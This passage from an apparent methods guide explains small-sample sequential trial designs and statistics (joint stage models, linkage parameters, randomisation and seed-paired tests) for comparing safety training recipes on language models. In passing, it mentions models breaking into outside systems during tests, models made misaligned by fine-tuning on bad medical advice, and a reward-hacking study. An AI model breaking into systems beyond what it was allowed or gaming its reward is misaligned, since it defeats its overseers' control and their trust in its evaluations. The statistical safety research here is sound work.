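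Even a complete rollback does not make a failed unit equivalent to a new one, because the units that fail tend to be harder to make safe. Suppose each unit is a separate pretrained model, and half the models are easy to make safe and half are hard. A and B each work on 80% of easy models and 20% of hard ones, so each has a response rate of 50%. Of the models that fail on A, 80% are hard. If the team rolls back all the models that failed on A and applies B, it will work on 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80%, or 32% of them. B then looks much worse than A, even though they are equally good and there is no carry-over.

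This problem disappears if every run starts from the same base model. Restoring the checkpoint then gives every unit the same model, so a failure on A means only that A did not work with that seed. Applying B to a restored copy with a new seed is just another first-stage run of B. The team can pool the results, but it has in effect run a single-stage design with more units, and could have assigned the extra runs at the start without waiting for A to fail. Re-randomising after a rollback adds something beyond a single-stage design only when the units differed before the first stage, for example because they came from different pretraining runs.

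### Continue, add or roll back

When a model fails a safety test after one intervention, developers have to decide what to do with it. In September 2026 Anthropic, writing after incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during tests, said it was fixing or removing training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, and expanding its alignment training. Fixing an environment pays off when developers train a model again, whereas extra alignment training can go on top of an existing model. A team whose model has failed on A has three main options:

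- Continue: train the failed model for another stage with A.
- Add: train the failed model with B.
- Roll back and switch: restore the checkpoint from before A and train that with B.

Re-randomising the failures is the most direct way to find out which option works best, and existing studies answer only parts of that question. Epifano gave a short round of further training to models that the bad medical advice had already made misaligned. Training on corrected medical answers left the rate of misaligned answers 12.5 percentage points lower than the same amount of training on ordinary chat did (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 19.2, with three pairs of runs). Corrections to other medical questions worked about as well as corrections to the questions in the original data. The further training resembles the "add" option, and the results suggest that the choice of added data matters.

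Epifano also repeated the original fine-tuning from the start with cleaner data, which is close to rolling back and switching. The misaligned share of answers was 28.5% with the original data, 26.8% after deleting a quarter of the bad rows, and 19.5% after correcting the same rows. Correcting half the rows lowered it to 14.1%. The two experiments used different amounts and kinds of training, so we can't tell from them whether repairing a failed model beats starting again.

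A SMART could compare the options directly. Researchers would randomise runs to start with A or B and test each model after a fixed number of steps. Responders would stop there. Each non-responder would go at random to one of the three options for a second stage of the same length, followed by the same test. With two starting configurations and three options, the design compares six sequences:

| First stage | If the model fails | Second stage |
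|---|---|---|
| A | Continue | A, on the failed model |
| A | Add | B, on the failed model |
| A | Roll back and switch | B, on the restored checkpoint |
| B | Continue | B, on the failed model |
| B | Add | A, on the failed model |
| B | Roll back and switch | A, on the restored checkpoint |

If the first configuration works in a share p of runs, and the follow-up option rescues a share q of the failures, the whole sequence succeeds in p + (1 − p)q of runs. Suppose A works in 50% of runs and B in 40%. If continuing with A rescues 20% of its failures and adding B rescues 50%, the sequences succeed in 60% and 75% of runs. If all runs share one base model, rolling back and switching to B rescues 40% of the failures, because that is B's ordinary response rate, so the sequence succeeds in 70% of runs. Rolling back and trying A again with a new seed would raise this to 75%, so that option is also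 worth considering.

The difference in success rate between "add" and "roll back and switch" also directly measures carry-over, because both options apply B to models that failed on A and differ only in whether A's changes remain. In the example, B succeeds on 50% of these models when added to A and 40% after a rollback, so keeping A's changes helps by ten percentage points. A standard snSMART assumes that this difference is zero, and a few runs of each option would at least reveal a large violation.

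The result also depends heavily on the test. An added intervention might suppress a problem on the standard questions but leave it intact under other prompts, as happened in Dubiński and colleagues' models. A test that uses only standard questions would then favour "add" over "roll back and switch" even though the problem remained. The team should include prompts that resemble the data behind the original failure, and perhaps retest after harmless fine-tuning, as Sam and colleagues did with their pretrained models.

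Such a trial is too big for the safety team. Twelve runs, six for each starting configuration, would produce about one failed model for each row of the table at a 50% failure rate. Getting ten failed models per row would take 120 first-stage runs and 60 second-stage runs, which may be feasible for small fine-tuning jobs but not for pretraining. If the developers have already decided to start with A, they can drop the B half of the table, which halves both numbers. The team could also copy each failed model and try both "continue" and "add" on it, so that the comparison no longer depends on which models were randomly assigned to each option.

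## Estimating effects from both stages together

In the twelve-unit example, pooling recipe C's results into five responses out of eight assumes that an earlier failure does not affect how a unit responds to C. The joint stage model drops this assumption. It uses outcomes from both stages and adds multipliers, called linkage parameters, that let second-stage response rates differ from first-stage rates.

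### The joint stage model

The Bayesian version comes from Wei, Braun and colleagues (2018), in *A Bayesian analysis of small n sequential multiple assignment randomized trials (snSMARTs)*. Each configuration m has a response rate, π_m, which is the quantity the researchers want. In the first stage, a unit on m responds with probability π_m. Its chance of responding in the second stage depends on how the first one went:

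| First-stage result | Second configuration | Chance of responding in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to m | m again | β_1m × π_m |
| Did not respond to m | m′, one of the other two | β_0m × π_m′ |

In statistical notation, the model is:

Y_i1 ~ Bernoulli(π_m)

Y_i2 | Y_i1 ~ Bernoulli[(β_1m π_m)^Y_i1 × (β_0m π_m′)^(1 − Y_i1)]

Y_i1 is 1 if unit i responds in the first stage and 0 if it does not, and Y_i2 is defined the same way for the second stage. Bernoulli(p) means a yes-or-no outcome with probability p of a yes. For a responder, the second bracket has an exponent of zero and becomes 1, which leaves β_1m π_m. For a non-responder, the first bracket becomes 1, which leaves the second.

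The second-stage data help because the same π appears in both stages. A unit that fails on A and then responds to C raises the estimate of π_C by an amount that depends on β_0A.

The linkage parameter for non-responders, β_0m, compares units that have failed on m with new ones. If it is 0.5, the next configuration works half as often on them as it would on new units. If it is 1, the failure makes no difference, and the researchers can add up the counts from both stages. The parameter for responders, β_1m, is usually above 1, because units that have responded once tend to be the easier ones. It cannot exceed 1/π_m, because the probability of a second response, β_1m × π_m, cannot exceed 1. A configuration that works in 75% of units can therefore have a β_1m of at most 1.33.

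β_0m may be below 1 because the units that failed are harder cases, the first configuration left a harmful effect, or the condition got worse between the stages. The model uses a single multiplier for all of these, so their effects cannot be separated. That is acceptable if the only aim is to estimate π_m, as long as the true multiplier is the same for all the units the model applies it to.

### Priors

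*snSMART Design in Rare Disease Research* (Kidwell, 2020) lists the priors for ARAMIS, the skin vasculitis trial. Each drug's response rate has a Beta(0.4, 1.6) prior, with a mean of 20% and the weight of two patients. The investigators chose 20% because they thought about that many patients would improve spontaneously on an ineffective drug. The prior for β_0 is uniform between 0 and 1, so on average β_0 halves the second-stage response rate of non-responders. The prior for β_1 is a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a mean of 1.5.

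At an FDA workshop in 2023, Kidwell explained that the linkage parameters are meant to give second-stage data less weight without discarding them. She suggested that in a trial of 60 people, the priors might carry as much weight as data from two or three participants. The safety team cannot keep its priors that small relative to its data, because it has four first-stage runs per recipe and even a prior equivalent to two runs has half their weight.

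The ARAMIS priors also exclude values of β_0 above 1, where a failed first treatment makes the second one work better. That may be reasonable for patients who switch drugs. It is less safe for a model that continues training after a failed recipe, because one round of training can prepare a model for the next, as in Acikgoz and colleagues' experiments. For the design with a placebo and two doses, Wang and colleagues use a Gamma(2, 2) prior, which has a mean of 1 and allows values above and below it. This prior is probably a better starting point for training runs, unless the team restores the earlier checkpoint.

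### The twelve units by hand

The simplest analysis fixes β_0 at 1, gives each recipe a uniform prior and leaves out the second readings from the five responders. The uniform prior adds one success and one failure to the real counts. The posterior is a Beta(a, b) distribution, with mean a/(a + b) and variance ab/[(a + b)²(a + b + 1)].

In the first stage, C had three responses and one failure. The posterior is Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.18. Adding the four units that moved to C brings the total to five responses and three failures. The posterior becomes Beta(6, 4), with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.15.

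The same steps give one response in six uses for A and one in five for B. The probability that C is better than A rises from 90% with first-stage data alone to 95% with data from both stages. The probability that C is better than B rises only from 90% to 92%, because B gained just one extra observation.

If the team used the ARAMIS prior, which has a mean of 20%, C's pooled estimate would fall from 0.60 to 0.54. The second stage lowered the estimate by about as much, from 0.67 to 0.60.

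### When a first failure is informative

Fixing β_0 at 1 is wrong if some units are harder than others. In the earlier rollback example, each recipe worked on 50% of fresh models but only 32% of models on which the other had failed, so the true β_0 is 0.32/0.50, or 0.64. Models that respond are mostly easy, and the same recipe with a new seed would work on 68% of them, so β_1 is 0.68/0.50, or 1.36.

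With β_0 set to 0.64, C's posterior density is proportional to:

π⁵ (1 − π) (1 − 0.64π)²

Each of C's five responses contributes a factor of π (the constant 0.64 cancels out), the first-stage failure contributes 1 − π, and each of the two second-stage failures contributes 1 − 0.64π. The posterior mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.16. This mean is higher than C's estimate from the first stage alone, because a 50% response rate among mostly hard units suggests a rate of about 78% (0.50/0.64) in fresh ones.

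The table compares the posterior means, with standard deviations in brackets. In the last column, β_0 is unknown and has a uniform prior between 0 and 1.

| Recipe | First stage only | Both stages, β_0 = 1 | Both stages, β_0 = 0.64 | Both stages, β_0 unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 (0.18) | 0.25 (0.14) | 0.28 (0.16) | 0.29 (0.16) |
| B | 0.33 (0.18) | 0.29 (0.16) | 0.31 (0.17) | 0.31 (0.17) |
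| C | 0.67 (0.18) | 0.60 (0.15) | 0.70 (0.16) | 0.70 (0.16) |

C has the highest estimate in every column, but the choice of β_0 changes that estimate by ten percentage points, which could matter if the team needed a recipe that works at least two-thirds of the time. The second stage cuts C's standard deviation by 17% if β_0 is known to be 1, but by only about 12% if β_0 is unknown.

### Why a dozen units cannot estimate β_0

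The last column estimates β_0 from the data, but this does little to solve the problem because the data contain very little information about β_0. Its posterior mean is 0.57, with a 95% credible interval from 0.16 to 0.97, compared with 0.03 to 0.98 under the uniform prior. The results are only about twice as probable with β_0 = 0.64 as with β_0 = 1.

β_0 is a ratio of two response rates, each estimated from a few units. C worked in two of four second-stage uses and three of four first-stage uses, which gives a ratio of 0.67 with an approximate 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.1. The three non-responders that moved to A or B add little information, because those recipes seldom work on any unit, so three failures would be unsurprising at any plausible β_0.

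By a rough calculation, the team would need about 100 first-stage units for a typical 95% interval for β_0 to exclude 1. This assumes that every recipe works half the time and that the true β_0 is 0.64, in which case the standard error of the logarithm of the estimated β_0 is about √(5.25/N) for N first-stage units. ARAMIS, with 90 planned patients, is just under 100.

Larger trials have had similar trouble with second-stage questions. *A joint longitudinal-survival framework for dynamic treatment regimen evaluation* (2026) reanalysed a prostate cancer trial that had re-randomised 40 non-responders. Neither the paper's model nor a standard weighted estimator could distinguish between the second-stage strategies. Comparing that trial's twelve strategies is much harder than estimating one multiplier, but the safety team has only seven non-responders.

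In an experiment this small, the prior for β_0 therefore largely determines how much weight the second stage gets. If all runs start from the same base model and non-responders go back to the checkpoint, β_0 is 1 by design. If the units differ, a team could base the prior on the developer's records of earlier failed runs and the results of retrying them. Otherwise the team can report its results for several values of β_0, as in the table, and check whether the choice of recipe changes.

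### Two linkage parameters or six

The model comes in two versions. The simpler one has two linkage parameters, β_0 for all non-responders and β_1 for all responders. The fuller one has six, with a separate β_0m and β_1m for each of the three first configurations, so the linkage after a failure on A can differ from the linkage after a failure on B.

The six-parameter version has nine unknowns, counting the three response rates. The safety team has 19 results to estimate them from, or 24 with the second readings from responders. The multiplier for units that failed on C would depend on the single run that moved from C to A. With a dozen units, the two-parameter version is the only practical choice, even though it makes the stronger assumption.

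The six-parameter version also has a limitation, because it applies the same multiplier whichever configuration a non-responder gets next. Suppose A and B work as in the rollback example, while C works on 90% of easy models and 50% of hard ones. Among the models that fail on A, B's multiplier is 0.64, but C's response rate falls only from 70% to 58%, a multiplier of 0.83. A single β_0A covers both, so the six-parameter version will tend to overestimate C and underestimate B. Stronger configurations tend to lose less of their response rate on hard cases, so this problem is likely whenever configurations differ a lot.

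Researchers can also use the model to estimate how often a whole sequence works. *BJSM binary*, the documented source code for the Bayesian analysis, gives the response rate at the end of the second stage for units that start on A, stay if they respond and switch to B if they do not:

π_A² β_1A + (1 − π_A) π_B β_0A

The first term is the probability that a unit responds to A in both stages. A patient who relapses in the second stage counts as a failure, but a team can keep a model that has passed its test. For training runs the first term is therefore π_A, which corresponds to p in the earlier formula p + (1 − p)q.

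With that change, the two-parameter version always gives a higher success rate to starting with the better recipe, as long as β_0 is below 1. Trying C and then A beats the reverse order by (π_C − π_A)(1 − β_0). With the estimates for β_0 = 0.64, about 75% of runs succeed with C first and 60% with A first. This version cannot represent a case like Murphy's, in which the best second treatment depends on the first, or one in which the weaker recipe is the better one to start with. A team that suspects such an interaction needs the six-parameter version and many more units.

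### The log-Poisson joint stage model

A frequentist version of the model needs no priors. *JSRM binary*, the source code for this version, fits a regression in which the logarithm of the expected response is a sum:

log E(Y) = α_m + γ

Here α_m is the logarithm of the response rate of the unit's current configuration. The term γ is zero in the first stage. In the second stage it takes one value for units that responded in the first stage and another for those that did not. Exponentiating turns the sum into a product, where the exponential of α_m is π_m and the exponentials of the two γ values are β_1 and β_0. The six-parameter version has a separate pair of γ values for each first-stage configuration.

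The regression treats each yes-or-no outcome as a Poisson count. This is technically wrong, since a Poisson count can exceed 1, but it makes the logarithmic form easy to fit. The method then corrects the standard errors with generalised estimating equations, which treat each unit's two outcomes as a cluster and measure how much the clusters vary.

Fitting this model to the twelve units, again without the responders' second readings, gives response rates of 20% for A, 22% for B and 83% for C, with a β_0 of 0.51. C's estimate is higher than in any of the Bayesian analyses, and higher than its raw first-stage rate of 75%, partly because there is no prior to pull it down. The other six points come from the Poisson approximation, since fitting the same rates and β_0 by maximum likelihood, with outcomes modelled as yes-or-no, gives C about 77%. The approximation also doesn't cap response rates,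 so in a small experiment a fitted rate can exceed 100%. Cluster-based standard errors tend to be too small with as few as twelve clusters.

Wang and colleagues recommend frequentist fits alongside the Bayesian fit, as a sensitivity analysis. The comparison is useful in a trial of 90 patients, where a large gap would suggest that the priors have too much influence on the estimates. With twelve runs, the two kinds of fit will often disagree for reasons unrelated to the recipes.

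### The weighted Z statistic

Roy Tamura and colleagues' original approach is simpler. Instead of modelling how the stages are linked, it compares two treatments within each stage and averages the gaps:

Z = [w d₁ + (1 − w) d₂] / √[w² V₁ + (1 − w)² V₂]

d₁ and d₂ are the gaps in response rate in the first and second stages, V₁ and V₂ are their estimated variances, and w is the weight on the first stage (0.7 in the original ARAMIS plan). In a large trial, a Z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

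This method does not need a value for β_0. If two treatments are equally good and β_0 is the same for everyone, the expected gap is zero in both stages, whatever β_0 is. If one treatment is better, a β_0 below 1 shrinks both the second-stage gap and the weighted average. With β_0 at 0.64 and ARAMIS's weights, the average is 89% of the true gap. However, Z only tests for a difference and does not estimate any treatment's response rate.

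In the second stage of the example, the units that moved to C had failed on A or B, and those that moved to A had failed on B or C, so the two groups may not be equally hard. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing A and C only among the units that failed on B. But this restriction discards data, and it may be why the original ARAMIS plan left out some second-stage results.

The statistic also relies on a normal approximation that fails with twelve units. C leads A by 50 percentage points in both the first stage (three of four against one of four) and the second (two of four against none of two). Estimating each group's variance separately gives Z = 2.2 and p = 0.03, but estimating the variance from a common response rate, as the hypothesis of no difference implies, gives Z = 1.8 and p = 0.07. For the first-stage data alone, the normal approximation with separate variances gives p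 = 0.10, while Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.49. The calculation also does not account for the team picking C for the comparison because it had the best results.

### Simulations of bias and error

Wei and colleagues used simulated trials to compare the Bayesian model with the log-Poisson model and with standard analyses of the first stage alone. Their measures included bias (whether estimates are too high or too low on average), root-mean-square error (the typical distance from the truth, which combines bias and random variation), and the width and coverage of 95% intervals. The Bayesian model had a smaller error and narrower intervals than the alternatives in what they call "realistic settings".

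The comparison with standard first-stage analyses mixes two advantages, because the Bayesian model uses both the second-stage data and a prior. *Design and Methodological Improvements* (Kidwell, 2025) describes a larger set of comparisons that can separate the two. They include plain first-stage response rates and a Bayesian model fitted only to the first stage, which uses the prior but not the second-stage data. The smallest of these simulated trials, with 45 patients, was almost four times the size of the safety team's experiment.

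Kidwell's 2020 slides chart the bias and error of the Bayesian and log-Poisson models for each of three treatments, on axes that run from −5 to +1 percentage points for bias and from 5 to 9 for error. With 30 patients per drug, as in ARAMIS, a response rate estimated from the first stage alone has a standard error of 8 to 9 points, so adding the second stage reduces the error in a trial like that by a few points at most.

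Another test used SPITFIRE, the trial in boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Only summary results were available, so Kidwell's team simulated first-stage and second-stage data from them 30,000 times and compared three analyses. The outcome was the difference from placebo in how far a boy can walk in six minutes. Kidwell's slides for the FDA workshop give the estimates in what are presumably metres, with 95% intervals:

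| Analysis | Low dose minus placebo | High dose minus placebo |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 1.8 (−22.6 to 26.0) | 11.5 (−12.5 to 35.4) |
| Bayesian joint stage model | 1.8 (−16.6 to 19.5) | 11.4 (−5.8 to 28.6) |
| Joint model with natural history data | 1.6 (−15.6 to 19.1) | 10.9 (−6.4 to 28.1) |

The joint model's intervals are 26% and 28% narrower than those from the first stage alone. An analysis of the first stage alone would need 80% to 95% more patients to be as precise. Adding outside data from a natural history study made little further difference. Every interval still includes zero, so the extra precision would not have changed the conclusion. Since the second-stage data were simulated, the gain depends on how well the simulation matched real patients' responses to a second treatment.

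### When the assumptions fail

According to the same slides, the Bayesian model has little or no bias and is robust when its assumptions are violated, but they include no figures for that robustness and don't list the violations tested. Gregory Levin, a statistician at the FDA, was more cautious at the workshop, saying that a primary analysis that includes second-stage data must rely on "fairly strong assumptions" about stable disease, confounding and carry-over. He thought a separate analysis of the second stage was always worthwhile for secondary questions.

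Whether a violation matters depends on the size of the experiment. Under ARAMIS's planning assumption, one drug works in 50% of patients and the other two each work in 25%. If the true β_0 is 0.64 but the analyst pools the counts as if it were 1, the estimates will average 42% for the best drug and about 22% for each of the others.

With 30 units per configuration, the pooled estimate for the best drug has a typical error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the first stage alone, so adding the second-stage data makes the estimate worse. With four units per configuration, the typical error is about 20 points for the pooled estimate and 25 for the first stage alone. Naive pooling is more accurate here because random error is so large that a bias of eight points hardly matters. The two methods break even at about 19 units per configuration. The gap between the best drug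 and the others matters more when choosing between them. Pooling estimates this gap better up to about 100 units per configuration, because the bias lowers both estimates and so partly cancels out.

So the safety team can tolerate a moderately wrong β_0 if the error is the same for every recipe, but an error that favours one recipe is more dangerous. Suppose that three recipes each work in 40% of fresh runs, but training with A makes a model twice as likely to respond to C. Units that fail on A then respond to C 80% of the time. Simple pooling gives C an average response rate of 47.5% and the other two 40%. More runs would only make the team more confident in this false difference. The linkage parameters would absorb some of the boost if the prior allowed β_0 to exceed 1, but none of it under the ARAMIS priors. Starting C from the checkpoint saved before A would remove the boost.

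Some trialists seem unwilling to rest their main result on these assumptions. *Multisystem Inflammatory Syndrome therapies in children (MISTIC)* is the protocol for a trial that compares three treatments for a severe inflammatory illness in children. It is the second trial with this design that Kidwell knew of in 2023. The main analysis is Fisher's exact test on the response rates. The investigators say only that they will consider the Bayesian joint stage model, and they plan a frequentist joint-stage regression, adjusted for differences between patients, as a sensitivity analysis.

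### The snSMART package

Wang and colleagues' package, snSMART, runs both versions of the model in the statistical language R. They released version 0.2.4 in October 2024. The package uses JAGS, a separate free program, to sample from the posterior, because the posterior no longer has a simple form like Beta(6, 4) once β_0 is unknown.

The worked example in Wang and colleagues' paper uses the design with a placebo and two doses. The placebo has a Beta(3, 17) prior, which has a mean of 15% and carries as much weight as data from 20 people. Kidwell suggested a weight of only two or three people at the workshop, but a placebo often has past data that can justify more. The priors on the two doses are nearly flat. The low dose beats placebo by an estimated 31 percentage points (95% credible interval 17 to 46), and the high dose beats the low dose by an estimated 33 points (18 to 49).

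The example also reports six linkage parameters. Five are between 0.86 and 1.07, and their intervals all include 1. The sixth, 0.38, appears to belong to people who did not respond to the high dose and stayed on it. Its interval runs from 0.06 to 0.75, and the estimate implies that about 28% of these people would respond in the second stage, compared with 73% of people starting the high dose. A low value makes sense because this is the only group in the design that repeats a treatment that has already failed. The interval for placebo responders, a small group, runs from 0.23 to 1.43.

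For the three-configuration design, the package fits six linkage parameters by default, so a team with a dozen runs should choose the two-parameter option. The package accepts missing second-stage outcomes and drops them from the calculation. Leaving these outcomes blank for the five responders, with two linkage parameters and uniform priors on the response rates and β_0, should reproduce the last column of the earlier table.

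The example in Wang and colleagues' introductory guide has 30 people and draws only 20 posterior samples, presumably so that it runs quickly. For a real analysis the team should draw tens of thousands, as the paper does with 60,000. The guide also sets the prior for β_0 to Beta(1.6, 0.4), which has a mean of 0.8, whereas the ARAMIS prior has a mean of 0.5. Both are defensible, but with twelve units the choice can affect the answer, so the team should fix its prior before seeing any results.

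## Tests and intervals when there are only a few runs

The safety team's posterior probabilities depend on a prior, so the team may also want a test that doesn't. With only a few runs, researchers can calculate an exact p-value by listing every way the random assignment could have gone.

### The smallest possible p-value

Suppose three runs use recipe A, three use recipe C, and every C run scores higher than every A run. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs get C. If the recipe makes no difference, all 20 are equally likely, and only two of them put the three highest scores under one recipe. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, the lowest possible with six runs split this way. With four runs per recipe there are 70 ways, and the lowest p-value is 2/70, or 0.029.

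Pass-or-fail results allow even fewer p-values. In the twelve-unit example, C succeeds in three of four first-stage runs and A in one of four. Of the 70 ways to assign the eight runs to the two recipes, four to each, 2 give one recipe all four successes and 32 give one recipe three. Fisher's exact test adds these to get a p-value of 34/70, or 0.49. With four successes among the eight runs, the only possible p-values are 0.029, 0.49 and 1.

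Teams often run both recipes from the same set of seeds and analyse the difference within each pair of runs. The usual exact test for pairs, the sign-flip test, calculates how often randomly assigning plus and minus signs to the differences would give an average at least as large as the observed one. Its smallest possible p-value is higher than the unpaired test's, because three pairs have only eight patterns of signs and four pairs have 16.

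| Runs per recipe | Lowest p-value, separate runs | Lowest p-value, paired runs | t multiplier, paired runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 4.30 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 | 2.78 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 | 2.57 |
| 7 | 0.0006 | 0.016 | 2.45 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 0.008 | 2.36 |

*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares two training objectives for a small code-repair model, with three seeds for each. After one round of corrections, models trained with the new objective repaired 18.9% of broken programs on average, against 13.9% with the standard one, and the worst run with the new objective beat the best run with the standard one by 4.4 percentage points. A two-sided Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the ranking of the runs, gave a p-value of exactly 0.10 on all four measures, the lowest possible with three separate runs per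 objective. Welch's t-test, which also uses the size of the gap, gave p-values between 0.003 and 0.008 on the same runs.

The t-test gives lower p-values because it assumes that run scores follow a normal distribution, which nobody can check with three runs. Here the average gaps were 7 to 12 times the standard deviation between seeds, so the conclusion hardly depends on that assumption. It would depend on it if the gap were only two or three standard deviations, and a team should then report both tests and every run's score.

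### A randomisation test for both stages

The same method works for the two-stage design. It starts from the hypothesis that no recipe matters for any unit at either stage, which implies that each unit would have had the same results whatever recipes it was given. In the example, five units would always respond in the first stage, two would always fail and then respond, and five would always fail twice. The team can then redraw the assignments:

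1. Divide the twelve units into three groups of four. There are 34,650 ways to do this.
2. Send each of the seven non-responders to one of the two recipes it has not had. There are 2⁷ = 128 ways.
3. For each of the 4,435,200 combinations, credit every response to the recipe the unit was on at the time, and calculate a summary measure of how far the recipes differ.
4. Count the share of combinations in which the measure is at least as large as in the real experiment. That share is the p-value.

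A computer can go through all the combinations quickly, or sample 100,000 of them at random.

One possible measure is the largest number of responses credited to any one recipe. Recipe C has five, three from the first stage and two from the second. Some recipe gets five or more in 436,800 of the combinations, so the p-value is 0.098. With first-stage data alone, the p-value is 0.45, the chance that some recipe gets three or more of the five responses. The second stage strengthens the evidence considerably, but the result is still not significant at the 5% level.

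If the team instead uses the highest pooled response rate as its measure (C's five out of eight), the p-value changes to 0.16. Both measures are valid, but the team has to pick one before it sees the results.

This test does not need a value for β_0, the linkage parameter that is so hard to estimate in the joint stage model. Some units may be harder than others, but each unit's difficulty stays the same in every redraw. However, the hypothesis also rules out differences in carry-over. If the three recipes are equally good on fresh models but A primes a model for C, the hypothesis is false, and a low p-value could reflect that priming. The test also does not estimate any recipe's response rate.

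The randomisation test works less well for comparing just two recipes. Even if A and C are interchangeable, B may be different, so the team has to keep every assignment to B fixed and redraw only the choices between A and C. There are 70 ways to divide the eight units that started on A or C, and eight ways to send B's three failures to A or C, which makes 560 combinations instead of 4.4 million. Interchangeable also has to mean that A followed by C gives the same results as C followed by A, which is a stronger claim than that the two recipes are equally good. Counting responses as before, the p-value for C against A is between 0.14 and 0.26, depending on whether the two units that responded late started on A or on B.

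### Intervals based on the t distribution

If the outcome is a score, such as the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses, the usual 95% interval for the true mean is the average over n runs plus or minus t × s/√n. Here s is the standard deviation between runs, and t is a multiplier that allows for the error in estimating s from few runs. It is 1.96 in a large sample, 3.18 with four runs and 4.30 with three. The interval assumes that the runs are independent and their scores roughly normal.

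The multiplier can change the conclusion. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on pairs of better and worse answers, choosing the training prompts either at random or by how much automated judges disagreed on them. Over three shared seeds, choosing by disagreement scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The interval for the average difference runs from −0.023 to 0.069, and the exact sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.25, the lowest possible with three seeds. With the large-sample multiplier of 1.96, the interval would have run from 0.002 to 0.044 and wrongly suggested a reliable gain.

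Afrin and Shihab add that this result does not show the two methods are equally good, because the interval includes differences large enough to matter in either direction. To show that two methods are equally good, researchers need to decide in advance what difference is too small to care about and then demonstrate that the true difference is smaller. Monea and colleagues used such an equivalence test in their three-seed check of language-model architectures. Two variants differed by less than 0.01 in validation loss (p = 0.003), while the smallest gap between their preferred design and any alternative was 0.015. Three seeds were enough because the runs varied very little, which may not be true of safety scores.

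The estimate of s can be badly wrong. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, a 2026 paper on errors in the memory that an AI agent writes for itself, compares three seeds with 44 seeds of the same experiment. With three seeds, the variation between seeds appeared close to zero, but the larger sample showed that it was not. The t multiplier allows for this kind of error on average, but a team that happens to draw three similar runs will still get an interval that is much too narrow.

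### Pairing runs by seed

If two recipes share a seed, their runs can start from the same weights and see the data in the same order, so some of the luck affects both and cancels out in the difference. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) gives the formula:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

X and Y are the scores of the two runs, and their covariance is positive when seeds that give one recipe a high score tend to do the same for the other. If the two recipes' scores have equal variance and correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ.

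Pairing leaves fewer degrees of freedom for estimating the variation. Three pairs leave two, while two separate groups of three runs leave four, so pairing raises the t multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.78 to 4.30. With three seeds, pairing therefore narrows the interval only if the correlation ρ between paired runs is above about 0.58. With four seeds, the threshold is about 0.41.

How strongly a shared seed links two runs depends on what the seed controls. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) calls its comparison a genuine paired design because the seed sets both the initial weights and the data order for all four methods. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) uses different training images for each configuration, so runs with the same seed number follow different paths. It treats the pairing mainly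 as a way to avoid comparing arbitrary sets of seeds. Safety recipes that train on different data are closer to this second case.

The benefit of pairing runs by seed can also vary within one project. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers*, Monea, Ramji and colleagues (2026) trained several architectures on the same four seeds at 150 million parameters. For two hybrid models, the separate 95% intervals for perplexity (a measure of prediction error) touched, at 15.77 ± 0.02 and 15.73 ± 0.02, but the paired difference was clear at 0.04 ± 0.01. For another pair of models, the difference was 0.07 ± 0.09, about as uncertain as if the seeds had been unrelated. The paper's one-sided test gave p = 0.048 for that comparison, although the two-sided interval includes zero. A one-sided test counts evidence in one direction only, which halves the p-value here. This is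 legitimate if the team chose the direction in advance and would treat a result the other way as no finding.

According to *Auditing Contextual Knowledge in Multimodal Inference* (2026), t intervals need independent and roughly normal paired differences, while sign-flip tests need differences that are equally likely to be positive or negative when there is no effect. The t-test and the sign-flip test can give quite different p-values. In *Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration* (2026), one method beat another in three of five seeds, and the t-test gave p = 0.475 and the sign-flip test 0.75. With five pairs, a sign-flip test cannot give a p-value below 0.063, so it needs at least six seeds to reach p < 0.05.

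### Corrections from clustered SMARTs

The log-Poisson model's standard errors tend to be too small when there are only a few units. Researchers have worked on the same problem in clustered SMARTs, which randomise whole groups, such as schools, and measure the people in them. A training run tested on many prompts has a similar structure, where the run corresponds to the school and the prompts to the people in it.

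Pan, Almirall and colleagues (2024), in *Finite-sample adjustments for comparing clustered adaptive interventions*, tested three main corrections:

- Use the t distribution instead of the normal, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus the number of estimated parameters.
- Multiply the estimated variance by n/(n − k), where n is the number of clusters and k the number of parameters.
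- Adjust the variance for the fact that a fitted model lies closer to its own data than the truth does, which makes the leftover errors look too small.

In 10,000 simulated trials per scenario, 95% intervals with only a minimal adjustment contained the true value as little as 75% of the time when there were 30 clusters or fewer. Using the t distribution with the third correction brought coverage close to 95%, though it was still slightly low with ten clusters. The number of people per cluster made almost no difference, which is another reason to doubt that extra prompts can make up for having too few runs.

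One study reanalysed random subsets of a trial of mental health support in 94 schools. In the smaller subsets, the minimally adjusted analysis more often found a significant effect for a comparison that had shown none in the full trial.

With twelve units and the four parameters of the simplest log-Poisson fit, the first two corrections alone make the safety team's intervals about 44% wider. The simulations used continuous outcomes and compared whole treatment strategies, so the coverage figures may not apply to pass-or-fail results or first-stage response rates.

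### How much the prior matters

Unlike an exact test, a Bayesian interval has no floor, because the prior adds information. A sceptical prior, which starts by assuming that the recipes are about equally good, shows how strong the evidence is. Suppose the team gives every recipe a prior worth ten runs, four of which responded. After both stages of the twelve-unit example, with β_0 fixed at 1, C's estimated response rate is 50% and A's is 31%, compared with 60% and 25% under uniform priors. The probability that C beats A is 87% under the sceptical prior, down from 95%. If the team would choose C at either probability, the choice of prior doesn't affect its decision.

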